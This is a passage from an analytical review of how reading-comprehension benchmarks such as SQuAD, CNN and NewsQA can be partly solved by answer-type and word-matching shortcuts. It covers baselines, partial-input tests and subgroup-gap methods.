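The markers make type matching harder by hiding whether an entity is a person or a place, so a system has to infer this from the surrounding words. But they also show which words in the article could be answers, so the system never has to consider a verb phrase or a common noun. If every article had the average of about 26 entities, a random guess would be right only about 4% of the time.

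Simple rules did much better than that. The table shows accuracy on the CNN test questions. The last two results come from *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016).

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most frequent entity in the article | 33.2 |
| Most frequent entity that is not in the question | 39.3 |
| Entity whose surroundings best match the question's words | 50.9 |
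| Best neural model from Hermann and colleagues | 63.8 |
| Feature-based classifier from Chen and colleagues | 67.9 |
| Neural model from Chen and colleagues | 73.6 |

The first rule ignores the question completely and still gets a third of the answers right, because a summary usually mentions whatever the article is mainly about. The feature-based classifier beat every neural model that Hermann and colleagues had tested. It ranks the entities using eight kinds of information:

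- whether the entity is in the article, and whether it is in the question;
- how often it occurs, and where it first occurs;
- whether the one or two words on either side match those around the blank;
- how close it is to other words from the question;
- whether it shares a sentence with an entity or verb from the question;
- whether it has the same grammatical link to a word as the blank does.

Chen and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured accuracy on the development set. Without the match between neighbouring words, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 60.5%. Without the entity's frequency, it fell to 63.7%, and no other removal lowered it by more than two points. So once the entities are marked, a system can get most of the score by counting them and comparing the words immediately around them.

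They also read 100 of the questions to find out what each required. In 13, the words around the blank also appeared around the answer in the article, and in 41 a single sentence paraphrased the question. Another 19 had only partial clues, such as a shared word or concept. Only two required information from several sentences. The remaining 25 contained serious processing errors or were too ambiguous for people to answer confidently, so an accuracy much above 75% would require some luck.

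The classifier got 66 of these questions right and the neural model got 74. Both got all 13 exact matches right. Most of the neural model's advantage came from the paraphrases, where it got 39 right and the classifier got 32. Recognising a paraphrase is a language skill, but Chen and colleagues argue that a model can do well on this dataset by finding one relevant sentence, without following the whole article.

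Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Who did What*, tried to remove the easy questions from a similar dataset. Every answer is a person, and each question offers two to five names from a news article. Random guessing would be right 32% of the time. Before filtering, choosing the first person in the article was right 60% of the time, and choosing the most frequently mentioned person was right 61% of the time. They discarded 49.9% of the dataset to bring these rules down to hardly better than chance.

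These questions came from the opening sentences of other news articles about the same events, so their answers were probably more prominent than most people in the news. Even so, the result matters for any baseline that picks the first name of the right type, because that baseline also uses the order of the names, which can be nearly as informative as knowing that the answer is a person.

### Adding a type score to a context score

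On SQuAD, answers can be any span, so a system has to find the candidates itself. Weissenborn and colleagues built a deliberately simple model for this, based on the combination of type and context matching described earlier. They call it a bag-of-words model, because it mostly ignores word order. It works in five steps:

1. It takes the expected answer type from the question. This is usually the question word, such as "who" or "how many". After "what" or "which", it is the first noun phrase, such as "year" in "what year did". The model converts these words into a vector.
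2. It lists every span of up to ten words in the passage and makes a vector for each one. The vector combines the span's first word, its last word, the average of all its words and the averages of the five words on each side. The neighbouring words can help to identify a type, as "president" does before "Obama".
3. A small neural network compares the two vectors and gives the span a type score. It learns from the training data which kinds of span answer which kinds of question, without using an NER program.
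4. The model marks the passage words that also appear in the question. A second set of marks gives partial credit for related words and more weight to rare ones. The model averages each set over the 5, 10 and 20 words to the left and right of the span. This gives 12 numbers, and their weighted sum is the context score.
5. It adds the two scores and chooses the span with the highest total.

For a span that starts at word s and ends at word e, the final score is:

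g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_context(s, e)

In the question about St. Kazimierz Church, all three date ranges should get high type scores, so the context score has to separate them. The church's name comes just before the correct dates, 1688–1692, but also just after the dates for Wilanow Palace. Counting nearby words regardless of position would not clearly favour either range. The model can still choose correctly if it has learned to weight words to the left of a candidate answer more heavily.

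The bag-of-words model scored 56.2 F1 on SQuAD's development set, compared with 51.0 for the earlier logistic regression. It scored 36.6 F1 on the NewsQA test set. Weissenborn and colleagues conclude that a very simple model can at least partly answer more than half of the questions in SQuAD and more than a third of those in NewsQA. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, however, and the model's exact-match score on SQuAD's development set was only 43.8.

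Their second model, FastQA, replaces the bag of words with a recurrent neural network that reads the passage in both directions. It condenses the question into a single vector, then predicts where the answer starts and ends. Most competing models at the time also compared each word of the question with each word of the passage. FastQA instead uses only the two sets of marks on passage words that appear in the question.

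The researchers added these marks one set at a time and measured the effect on the development set:

| Model | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without marks | 58.2 | 48.7 |
| With yes/no marks for question words | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| With weighted marks | 73.8 | 64.3 |
| With both | 74.9 | 65.5 |
| With both, and information about spelling (FastQA) | 76.3 | 67.6 |

A yes/no mark on each passage word raised F1 by 13.6 points. The network without marks already had the question vector, so it could learn to answer "when" with a date, but it had no easy way to tell which parts of the passage were relevant. Weissenborn and colleagues suggest that, without the marks, the network has to process the passage in a way that would suit any question someone might ask about it. The rule therefore depends on context matching as well as type matching, and a system that matches only types scores much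 lower.

The 13.6 points are not all due to a shortcut, though. A careful reader also has to find the relevant part of the passage, and words it shares with the question are a sensible place to start. FastQA can also learn more than the rule it was based on, because its network uses word order.

On the SQuAD test set, FastQA reached 77.1 F1. The best competing single models at the end of 2016 scored 77.3 and 77.9, and people scored 91.2. A version of FastQA with extra comparisons between question and passage reached 78.9. Weissenborn and colleagues compared the questions that only one of the two versions got right and found no systematic difference in question type, length or the reasoning required.

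### Which of FastQA's answers fit the rule

The researchers also examined some of FastQA's answers by hand, because a high score does not show that the system follows the rule. They judged that combined type and context matching covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and they attributed 35 of 55 errors directly to applying the rule.

FastQA's errors are better evidence than its correct answers, because a full reading of the passage would also produce the correct answers. One question asks for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives the date of the record high, 8 July 1905, and then that of the record low, 6 January 1913. FastQA got this wrong, and Weissenborn and colleagues attribute such errors to the model ignoring the punctuation and conjunctions that separate one statement from the next.

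These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole development set, where FastQA answered about 68% of questions exactly. If the samples are typical, the rule fits 88% of the correct answers and 64% of the errors:

0.88 × 68% + 0.64 × 32% ≈ 80%

The rule would then be consistent with about four in five of FastQA's answers, give or take several percentage points because the samples are small. It would correctly answer at least 60% of SQuAD questions (0.88 × 68%).

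That share is not limited to names and dates. The rule can also use types such as "religion" or "position", and one of the errors is on a question that asks what position Kurt Debus was appointed to (the answer is "Director"). The analysis supports the claim that matching type and context together can solve much of SQuAD, but it does not measure how much named entities contribute.

### Returning the first entity of the right type

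Sen and Saffari tested a much cruder rule that uses only named entities. Their first-word baseline runs a named-entity recognition (NER) program on the passage and chooses an entity based on the first word of the question. It answers "who" questions with the first person mentioned, "when" questions with the first date and "where" questions with the first location, while "what" questions get whichever organisation, event or work of art appears first. It ignores the rest of the question, so it does no context matching. A second baseline returns the first person in the passage for every question.

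They compared both baselines with BERT on five datasets. One, QuAC, consists of conversations about Wikipedia articles, but they treated each question separately. The table gives F1 scores and average passage lengths.

| Dataset | BERT | First-word baseline | Always a person | Words per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 120 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 35.9 | 24.1 | 96 |
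| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 25.2 | 8.9 | 746 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 17.2 | 6.0 | 395 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 709 |

The first-word baseline gets between 40% and 52% of BERT's score on every dataset except NewsQA, where it gets 19%. Sen and Saffari conclude that a system can answer some questions by extracting entity types, without needing most or all of the question.

Unanswerable questions may inflate these figures. All five datasets, in the versions used here, include such questions, and a blank answer to one earns full marks. Sen and Saffari do not say what the baselines return when the passage contains no suitable entity, or when the question begins with a word such as "how" that has no rule. If they return nothing in these cases, they get full marks whenever the question is unanswerable. Trained models leave answers blank on a better basis. Those that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested do so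 when the estimated probability that a question is unanswerable passes a threshold.

The always-a-person baseline scored 26.7 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, which is too high to explain without credit for blank answers. People make up only 12.9% of the answers in the SQuAD 1.1 development set, and about half of the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set are unanswerable, so a person should be the correct answer to only about 6% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Even if the first person in the passage were always the right one, the baseline would score about 6 F1, plus a little for answers that happen to include part of a name. Roughly 20 of its points almost certainly come from blank answers where the paragraph names nobody.

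The first-word baseline probably benefits in the same way. In SQuAD 1.1, about 30% of questions begin with "how" or "why" or take some other form for which the baseline has no rule. If the same share of unanswerable questions takes these forms, and the baseline leaves them blank, they would account for about 15 of its 30 points. The other 15 would come from the answerable half of the dataset, which implies an F1 of 30 on those questions. Its F1 there is likely to be lower, because the baseline would also leave a question blank when the paragraph has no entity of the right type.

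Unanswerable questions may also explain most of the first-word baseline's score of 17.2 on QuAC. QuAC's answers average 14 words, and a two-word name inside a 14-word answer earns an F1 of only 0.25, so extracting names should score very little. But *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of when language models decline to answer, lists 20% of QuAC's questions as unanswerable, and blank answers to most of these could account for nearly all of the baseline's points. The survey lists 50% of Natural Questions as unanswerable, but Sen and Saffari used only questions with a marked long answer, so the share in their version may differ.

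Blank answers also suggest that passage length could explain the differences between datasets. The always-a-person baseline scores above 24 on the two datasets with short passages and below 9 on the three with long ones. A long passage is more likely to name someone, which leaves fewer blanks, and it usually names more people, which makes the first one less likely to be correct. Sen and Saffari suggest instead that the baseline does badly on TriviaQA because the dataset's answers are more varied in type. This fits the results less well, because people are more common among TriviaQA's answers than among SQuAD's, at least for answers that are Wikipedia titles.

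The NewsQA scores therefore probably best reflect how well the rule finds answers, though blanks may raise those scores too. Separate scores for answerable questions would settle this. Without them, the 30.0 for SQuAD and 35.9 for Natural Questions are poor estimates of how many answers a system can find from entity types.

The baseline scores can be too low as well as too high. The first-word baseline always picks the first entity, even if the question mentions it, so a better rule could solve many questions that this one misses. In the CNN test, excluding entities mentioned in the question raised the accuracy of the most-frequent-entity rule by about six points. Context matching in FastQA produced larger gains.

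Even a perfect estimate of what the rule can solve would not show how BERT finds its answers. Sen and Saffari report only total scores for Natural Questions, 35.9 for the baseline and 73.5 for BERT, so we don't know how many of the baseline's correct answers BERT also got right. The totals therefore can't establish that half of BERT's score comes from picking out names.

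## Giving models only part of the question

To examine how a model finds its answers, researchers run partial-input tests, in which they withhold part of the question or passage and measure how many answers the model still gets right. If a model still selects "September 1876" when researchers cut the *Scholastic* question to "When", that word and the passage were enough to produce the answer.

There are two ways to run such a test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual one. Researchers reduce every training and test example to the part of the input they want to keep, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples, and test it on the reduced test examples. The model learns to use what it can of the remaining text, so its score gives an idea of how much information that text contains.

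The other way is to train a model on full questions and shorten them only in the test. This tests the model of interest, but that model was not trained on one-word questions, so its answers to them may be unpredictable. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object to both designs as tests of what a normal model relies on. The first design tests a different model, and the second cannot separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

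### Twelve datasets with shortened questions

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, shortened the questions in 12 datasets. Five were extractive, two had free-form answers and five were multiple-choice. They used BiDAF for the extractive and free-form datasets and another neural network for the multiple-choice ones. Each model received the whole passage but only the first four, two or one words of the question. They describe no retraining on the shortened questions.

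One of their examples is the question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one time expression, "November 2014". BiDAF gave this answer both to the full question and to the single word "When".

The table shows F1 scores for the extractive datasets. AddSent consists of SQuAD questions with misleading sentences added to the passages. The last column gives the percentage of questions on which BiDAF scored at least 0.5 F1 when given only the first two words of the question. The researchers took such a score as a sign that the model had found the right place in the passage.

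| Dataset | Average question length (words) | Full question | First 4 words | First 2 words | First word | At least 0.5 F1 from 2 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| AddSent | 12.3 | 50.4 | 29.7 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| NewsQA | 8.0 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | 29.7 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| QAngaroo | 3.6 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 49.8 |

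On SQuAD, BiDAF kept 58% of its score when given only the first four words of the question, 32% with the first two and 19% with the first. In "What company was founded in 1992?", the first word gives little information about the answer type, the first two specify it, and the first four add "founded", which a model can look for in the passage. The two-word test therefore comes closest to testing type matching, though a question that begins "What is" would still have no clear type. The rise of almost 20 points between two words and four is probably due in large part to context matching.

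BiDAF kept more of its score on NewsQA, where it reached 42% of its full score with only one word of the question. This is surprising if type matching is responsible, because NewsQA's passages are over four times as long as SQuAD's and should contain more candidate answers. News articles usually put the main facts first, so a model might learn to guess from the opening sentences. Sugawara and colleagues did not test BiDAF with no question at all, so their one-word scores include anything the model could guess from the passage alone.

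QAngaroo is the exception in the table, with BiDAF's score falling by only 1.8 points when the model gets just the first word instead of the full question. Each QAngaroo question is an entry from a knowledge base (a structured collection of facts) with a blank to fill, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first "word" is the whole relation, so it specifies both that the answer is a country and how that country is connected to the person. The cut removes only the person's name, so the small fall shows that BiDAF's score hardly depended on whose citizenship the question was about.

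Scores on the multiple-choice datasets also changed little. When the question was cut to one word, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 36.4% on RACE, a set of English exam questions, and rose from 34.3% to 34.9% on MCTest, a set of children's stories. Guessing would get 25% on both. Type matching is a poor explanation for these scores, because the wrong options are normally of the right type too. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that models can still score above chance because the wrong options appear less often in the passage than the right one, or not at all.

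### Easy and hard questions

The researchers then divided each dataset into easy and hard questions. They first found the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question, ignoring common words such as "the". In SQuAD, this sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of questions. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the others.

Sugawara and colleagues counted a question as hard if its answer was outside the passage sentence most similar to the question and BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard. Given the full question, BiDAF had an F1 of 45.2 on these, compared with 77.2 on the whole development set. They conclude that the usual scores may lead people to overestimate such systems.

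Part of this fall is built into the method, which sorts questions partly by the model's own failures. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and still gets 20 of those 80 right when given only the first two words of the question. Removing the 20 leaves 60 correct answers out of 80, or 75%. The score drops five points no matter how the model arrived at those 20 answers when it had the full text.

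Selecting the questions that models fail also picks up questions that are difficult for other reasons or badly written. When the researchers read samples from both subsets, they judged 13.3% of the hard SQuAD questions ambiguous, against 3.3% of the easy ones. They say this kind of filtering can introduce new biases, so they don't propose the hard subset as a new test.

The reported SQuAD figures are also slightly inconsistent. The hard questions are among the 23.7% whose answers lie outside the sentence most similar to the question, and BiDAF averaged 66.4 F1 on that group. If the hard questions made up two-thirds of the group and averaged 45.2, the rest would have to average above 100, the maximum. The true score on the hard questions must be a little higher, or there must be slightly fewer of them.

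*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies similar methods to AI judges, notes another limitation. A score on a hard subset reflects only the questions that a model gets right and the shortcut gets wrong. It leaves out questions that only the shortcut gets right. For BiDAF, these would be questions that it answered correctly from two words but missed when given the full question. Many such questions would suggest that the full model does something other than apply the shortcut.

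Sugawara and colleagues read samples of the questions, which gives more direct evidence about answer types. They took 30 questions from each subset of each dataset, 720 in all, and noted whether the passage offered more than one candidate answer, without knowing which subset a question came from or what the model had answered. The table gives the percentage of questions with a single candidate.

| Dataset | Easy questions | Hard questions |
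|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| AddSent | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| NewsQA | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| QAngaroo | 6.7 | 3.3 |

For SQuAD, these percentages represent seven easy questions and three hard ones. Weighted by subset size, they imply that about 21% of SQuAD questions have only one candidate. The samples are small, so the true share among easy questions could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 41%. Even at 41%, most easy questions would have at least two candidates, so answer type alone cannot explain why BiDAF does well on them.

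BiDAF sometimes failed even when there was only one candidate answer. Three SQuAD questions of this kind were classed as hard, which means that BiDAF had failed on them when given only their first two words. This may be because two words did not reveal the type of answer, which the researchers assumed the reader knew.

In QAngaroo, by contrast, very few questions have a single candidate, yet BiDAF scored 47.5 F1 when given only the relation. If the relation was a person's country, for example, the model must have had some way to choose among several countries without the person's name, perhaps by picking the one that the passage mentions most or that was a common answer in training.

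Sugawara and colleagues also measured how BiDAF's scores correlated with their labels across the datasets on which they used it. The scores had a correlation of 0.15 with having a single candidate answer, 0.27 with being answerable by simple word matching, and −0.29 with needing outside knowledge. All three correlations are weak, but BiDAF's success was more closely related to word matching than to having a single candidate.

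### BERT with half a question, one word or none

Sen and Saffari repeated the experiment with BERT on the five datasets they had used for their entity-picking rules. They trained on full questions and tested on the first half of each question, the first word or nothing. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | No words | First word | First half | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
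| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |

With no question, BERT scored 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0, more than twice its score with one word of the question. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise to greater success on unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues count 5,945 of these among the 11,873 questions in the development set, so a system that always declines to answer scores 50.1. BERT evidently declined nearly every time when the question was empty, and was more willing to mark an answer when given a word such as "When".

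Elazar and colleagues found the same result when they trained 12 models on SQuAD 2.0 passages without the matching questions. All 12 scored 50.1 or 50.2. The 49.5 is therefore no evidence of whether BERT can find answers without a question.

Shortening an unanswerable question can also make it answerable. SQuAD 2.0 includes the unanswerable question "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" The passage gives a projection of 9–88 cm, but from the third report. The first half of the question is "What was the projection of sea", and "9–88 cm" would be a sensible reply. Sen and Saffari did not change the expected answers, so the grading program would mark that reply wrong. This may be why BERT lost 39 points on SQuAD 2.0 when given half of each question, but only 12 or 13 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

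The gain from adding the first word to an empty question is a better guide to answer types on the other datasets. It was 17.6 points on Natural Questions and 12.9 on NewsQA, but only 2.2 on QuAC and 1.4 on TriviaQA. The gain on Natural Questions is probably large because its passages are short and many of its queries begin with "who", "when" or "where". BERT scored 50.3 on that dataset, well above the 35.9 from the rule that picks the first entity to fit the question word. The gains are only a rough guide, because these datasets also include unanswerable questions and the first word can change how often BERT declines to answer.

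Sen and Saffari compare BERT with BiDAF on TriviaQA. Keeping only the first word of each question cut BERT's score by 46%, from 58.7 to 31.8, and BiDAF's by 75%, from 49.3 to 12.5. They suggest that BERT may have overfitted more, learning more patterns specific to the dataset. But BiDAF was tested on 430 checked questions that all had answers, and BERT on a much larger set that included unanswerable questions. BERT also scored 30.4 with the question removed entirely, so the first word can account for very little of its apparent advantage over BiDAF.

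### Removing the whole question or the whole passage

Kaushik and Lipton used the retrained version of the test in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). For passage-only models, they gave each passage a random question but kept the correct answer, so the question was useless. For question-only models on SQuAD, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the answers to all the relevant questions among them. They could not delete the passage because a span-marking model needs some text to mark.

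On SQuAD, they used QANet, one of the best models at the time:

| Input | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Passage only | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| Question only | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task. Some other datasets were much easier to answer from partial input. On Who did What, where every answer is a person, a model given only the passage reached 52.2% accuracy, against 67.0% for the full model and about 32% for guessing. The dataset's creators had filtered the questions to make simple rules less effective, but they evidently missed other patterns. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorise facts about particular people.

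On the CNN questions, where markers replace the names, the passage-only model scored 38.3%, not far above the 33.2% from always choosing the most frequent entity. On ten-option named-entity questions from children's books, a question-only model scored 50.6%, compared with 74.9% for the full model.

A good part of BiDAF's score on one-word questions could have come from guessing prominent phrases in the passage, with no help from the answer type. BiDAF scored 14.9 F1 on SQuAD with only the first word of the question, and QANet scored 14.8 without any useful question. The comparison is loose because QANet was the stronger model and had been trained for that condition.

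But the low scores on SQuAD don't rule out type matching, because that shortcut needs both the question and the passage. A passage-only model has no information about whether the answer should be a date or a person, and a question-only model has no real passage to search. Feng and colleagues make the general point with an artificial dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They put a code word in each sentence so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model given one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model given both could label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

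Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard. They include Kaushik and Lipton's conclusion about SQuAD among those that need this caution. The shortened-question test is better suited to detecting type matching because it keeps the passage and a little of the question.

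Question-only tests are still useful for detecting other shortcuts. For example, in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them on SQuAD 2.0 to check whether a question's wording reveals that it is unanswerable.

### What a model can do and what it does

When a model answers from part of the input, that part was sufficient for the answer, but the model may still use the rest when it has the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A student has to cheat if the teacher hides the relevant text, but may still learn to do the task properly if the teacher provides it.

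They tested this on natural language inference. They selected examples that a model could label correctly from one sentence, or that a simple word-counting model got right, then edited the other text by hand to change the correct label. A model that relied only on the unedited sentence would keep giving the old label. The full model, a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, had never trained on edited examples. It chose the new label 75–90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% for the eighth, from "neutral" to "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). So it usually, but not always, used the text it could have ignored.

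Elazar and colleagues devised an automatic version that also works for span questions. They take a question that a model has answered, pair it with a passage from an unrelated example, and check whether the model changes its answer. On SQuAD 2.0, 12 models changed their answers 97.6–99.5% of the time, and the results for NewsQA were similar. However, a model that answered every "when" question with whatever date it could find would often pick a date from the new passage, and the metric as described would count that as a change too. Elazar and colleagues expect "no answer" when the passage is unrelated, and counting only that response would tell us more about type matching.

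Even a strict count would not distinguish comprehension from a combination of type matching and context matching. A random passage usually shares few words with the question, so a model that looks for shared words could detect the mismatch. The researchers acknowledge that a model can score nearly perfectly this way.

The same dispute has arisen over multiple-choice tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%, and 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question.

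Chandak and colleagues describe such results as a lower bound on the share of test items that can be solved without the question, because a better classifier might find more patterns. But the raw accuracies include lucky guesses. The model could score 39% on MMLU by solving only about 19% of the items and guessing at random on the rest. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might not use these patterns when it is given the question too.

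For that last point they cite *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024), which presents 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can do no better than chance. Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 language models on these questions and on the original datasets, and the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.9. If some models had ranked high on the original datasets because of patterns in the options, they should have ranked lower on the paired questions.

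This is good evidence that the shortcut does not decide which model ranks first. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because if all 12 models gained about the same amount from the shortcut, removing it would lower their scores without changing their ranking. Balepur and Rudinger limit their claim to rankings and warn that subtracting the choices-only score from the full score would not show how well a model does without the shortcut.

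That warning applies to SQuAD too. BiDAF scored 25.0 F1 from two words and 77.2 from the whole question, but it may have used the whole question when it had it, so 25 of the 77.2 points can't be attributed to type matching. The missing words also support context matching, so the other 52 points don't necessarily require comprehension. An equivalent of the paired questions would be two "when" questions about the same passage whose answers are different dates. A model that only looked for a date would have no basis for answering them differently.

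## Comparing questions where the shortcut works with questions where it fails

Shortened questions are unlike those a model was trained on, so its answers to them are hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the questions whole and comparing the model's scores on two groups from an existing dataset: questions where a shortcut is likely to help and questions where it isn't. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, divide questions by whether the passage contains other entities of the answer's type. But the groups will also differ in other ways, some of which would affect a careful reader too.

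### Measuring the gap

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, turned this comparison into a general procedure and applied it to seven features of SQuAD questions:

1. Compute the feature for every question in the development set. One feature is the number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. Choose a threshold and split the questions into two groups. For distance, the threshold is seven words.
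3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group, allowing repeats, and calculate the model's exact-match score on them. Do this 100 times.
4. For each group, drop the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of the scores. This leaves a range that covers the middle 95%.
5. Subtract the top of the weaker group's range from the bottom of the stronger group's range.
6. Try other thresholds and keep the one that gives the largest gap.

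Suppose a model answers 76% of the questions in one group correctly and 84% in the other. With draws of 800 questions, chance would spread the scores like this:

| | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole group | 76% | 84% |
| Middle 95% of the 100 scores | 73.0–79.0% | 81.5–86.5% |

The reported gap of 81.5 − 79.0 = 2.5 points is a deliberately cautious lower bound; the scores on the whole groups differ by eight points. If the model had scored 79% on the weaker group, the two ranges would have overlapped and the reported gap would have been zero, even though the scores would still have differed by five points.

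This allowance for chance, about 5.5 points in the example, depends on the number of questions drawn, which was 800. Drawing 5,000 from each group would reduce it to about two points and raise the reported gap to about six. The gaps are therefore more useful for comparing models or features than for estimating how many points a shortcut is worth.

### How much of a gap is natural difficulty

Some questions are harder for everyone. To estimate how much this contributes to the models' gaps, Mikula and colleagues took three annotators' answers to the same SQuAD questions, scored the annotators against one another, and calculated gaps in the same way as for the models.

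The five models that Mikula and colleagues trained on SQuAD scored 10.3 to 12.5 points lower on longer answers than on shorter ones, the largest gaps for any feature. But people scored 13.6 points lower. As Mikula and colleagues note, it is probably harder to decide where a long answer should start and end. The models' lower scores on long answers are therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

Human annotators' scores differed by only 0.3 points between questions whose answers were near words from the question and those whose answers were not, while the same five models had gaps of 4.7 to 8.6 points. Natural difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for the models' results, and this is much better evidence of context matching.

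But the human comparison has limits. Mikula and colleagues report the smallest gap among the annotators, which maximizes the amount by which the models' gap exceeds the human one. Questions can also be hard for models for reasons that don't involve shortcuts and don't affect people. For instance, a model trained on few "why" questions may do badly on them, which would widen any gap that puts most "why" questions in the weaker group.

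### The gap for named entities

One of the seven features is the number of named entities in the passage that match the question word, such as people for "who". Mikula and colleagues introduced it because they suspected several matching names or places might confuse a model. If so, the model might be treating question answering as the simpler task of finding entities.

The table gives the gaps in exact-match points for this feature and the two discussed above. The first five models were trained on SQuAD. T5 writes its answer instead of marking a span. T0 and Flan-T5 are related models trained to follow instructions on many tasks. Flan-T5's training tasks included SQuAD, but T0's did not.

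| Model | Matching entities | Distance from question words | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 2.5 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 3.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 2.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| T5-Large | 1.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| T0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.0 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.3 | 13.6 |

All five models trained on SQuAD had a larger entity gap than people, but the excess was small. BERT's gap was 2.5 points and people's was 0.7, an excess of 1.8 points. The allowance for chance is about the same for both, so it mostly cancels out. The weaker group contains 47% of the questions, so removing the excess would raise BERT's overall score by a little under one point. The excess for distance was 8.3 points, more than four times as large.

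RoBERTa-Base had a slightly larger entity gap than BERT, although it was pretrained on more text. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more text might make a model more likely to use entity recognition as a shortcut. But they warn against comparing gaps that are very close, and they trained each model only once. The ends of each range depend on the two or three most extreme of 100 scores, so repeating the draws could easily shift a gap by half a point. The 0.2-point difference between RoBERTa-Large and people is too small to interpret.

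T0 had the largest entity gap even though it was never trained on SQuAD, so training on SQuAD can't be the only source of such gaps. T0 also had the largest gap on answer length, so it may have had more trouble reproducing the exact wording of answers that were not short names or dates.

### What the entity count separates

For entities, BERT's gap was largest at a threshold of zero, so the procedure compared questions whose passages contained no matching entity with questions whose passages contained at least one. This differs from comparing questions that type matching can solve with questions that it can't.

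Three earlier examples would all fall into the group with at least one match. The only date in the *Scholastic* passage is the answer, the only date in the Super Bowl passage is the wrong answer, and the St. Kazimierz passage has three date ranges to choose from.

A different threshold would not solve this. A threshold of one would have put questions with several matching entities in their own group, but it would have combined questions that had a single match with those that had none. Type matching should be easy with one match and impossible with none, so these two effects could partly cancel out. Isolating the effect of competition would require excluding the questions with no match and comparing those with one match to those with several.

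Mikula and colleagues do not state whether the 5,006 questions (of 10,570) in the weaker group were those with or without a matching entity. They were probably those without, because other studies of SQuAD found higher exact-match scores on "who" and "when" questions, whose passages usually contain a suitable entity, and on questions with entity answers. If so, the gap shows that models do better when there is a name or date to find, but it is not evidence for the original suspicion that competing names cause errors.

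Choosing the threshold that gives the largest gap could also exaggerate the result, because one of several thresholds may look best by chance. Mikula and colleagues calculate a probability of about 95% that the true difference is at least as large as the reported gap, but their calculation doesn't account for having tried several thresholds. The problem is probably minor for entities, because they chose the threshold using BERT, and the same split gave slightly larger gaps for RoBERTa-Base and ELECTRA-Base.

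Errors by the NER program could have a greater effect. The program may miss an unusual name, or the question word may suggest the wrong type, as when the answer to a "who" question is "Students". Such errors put questions in the wrong group and usually make the two groups more alike. In the example with scores of 76% and 84%, suppose 15% of the questions in each group belonged in the other. The observed scores would be 77.2% and 82.8%, and the difference would shrink from 8 points to 5.6. After the allowance for chance, the reported gap would fall from 2.5 points to almost zero.

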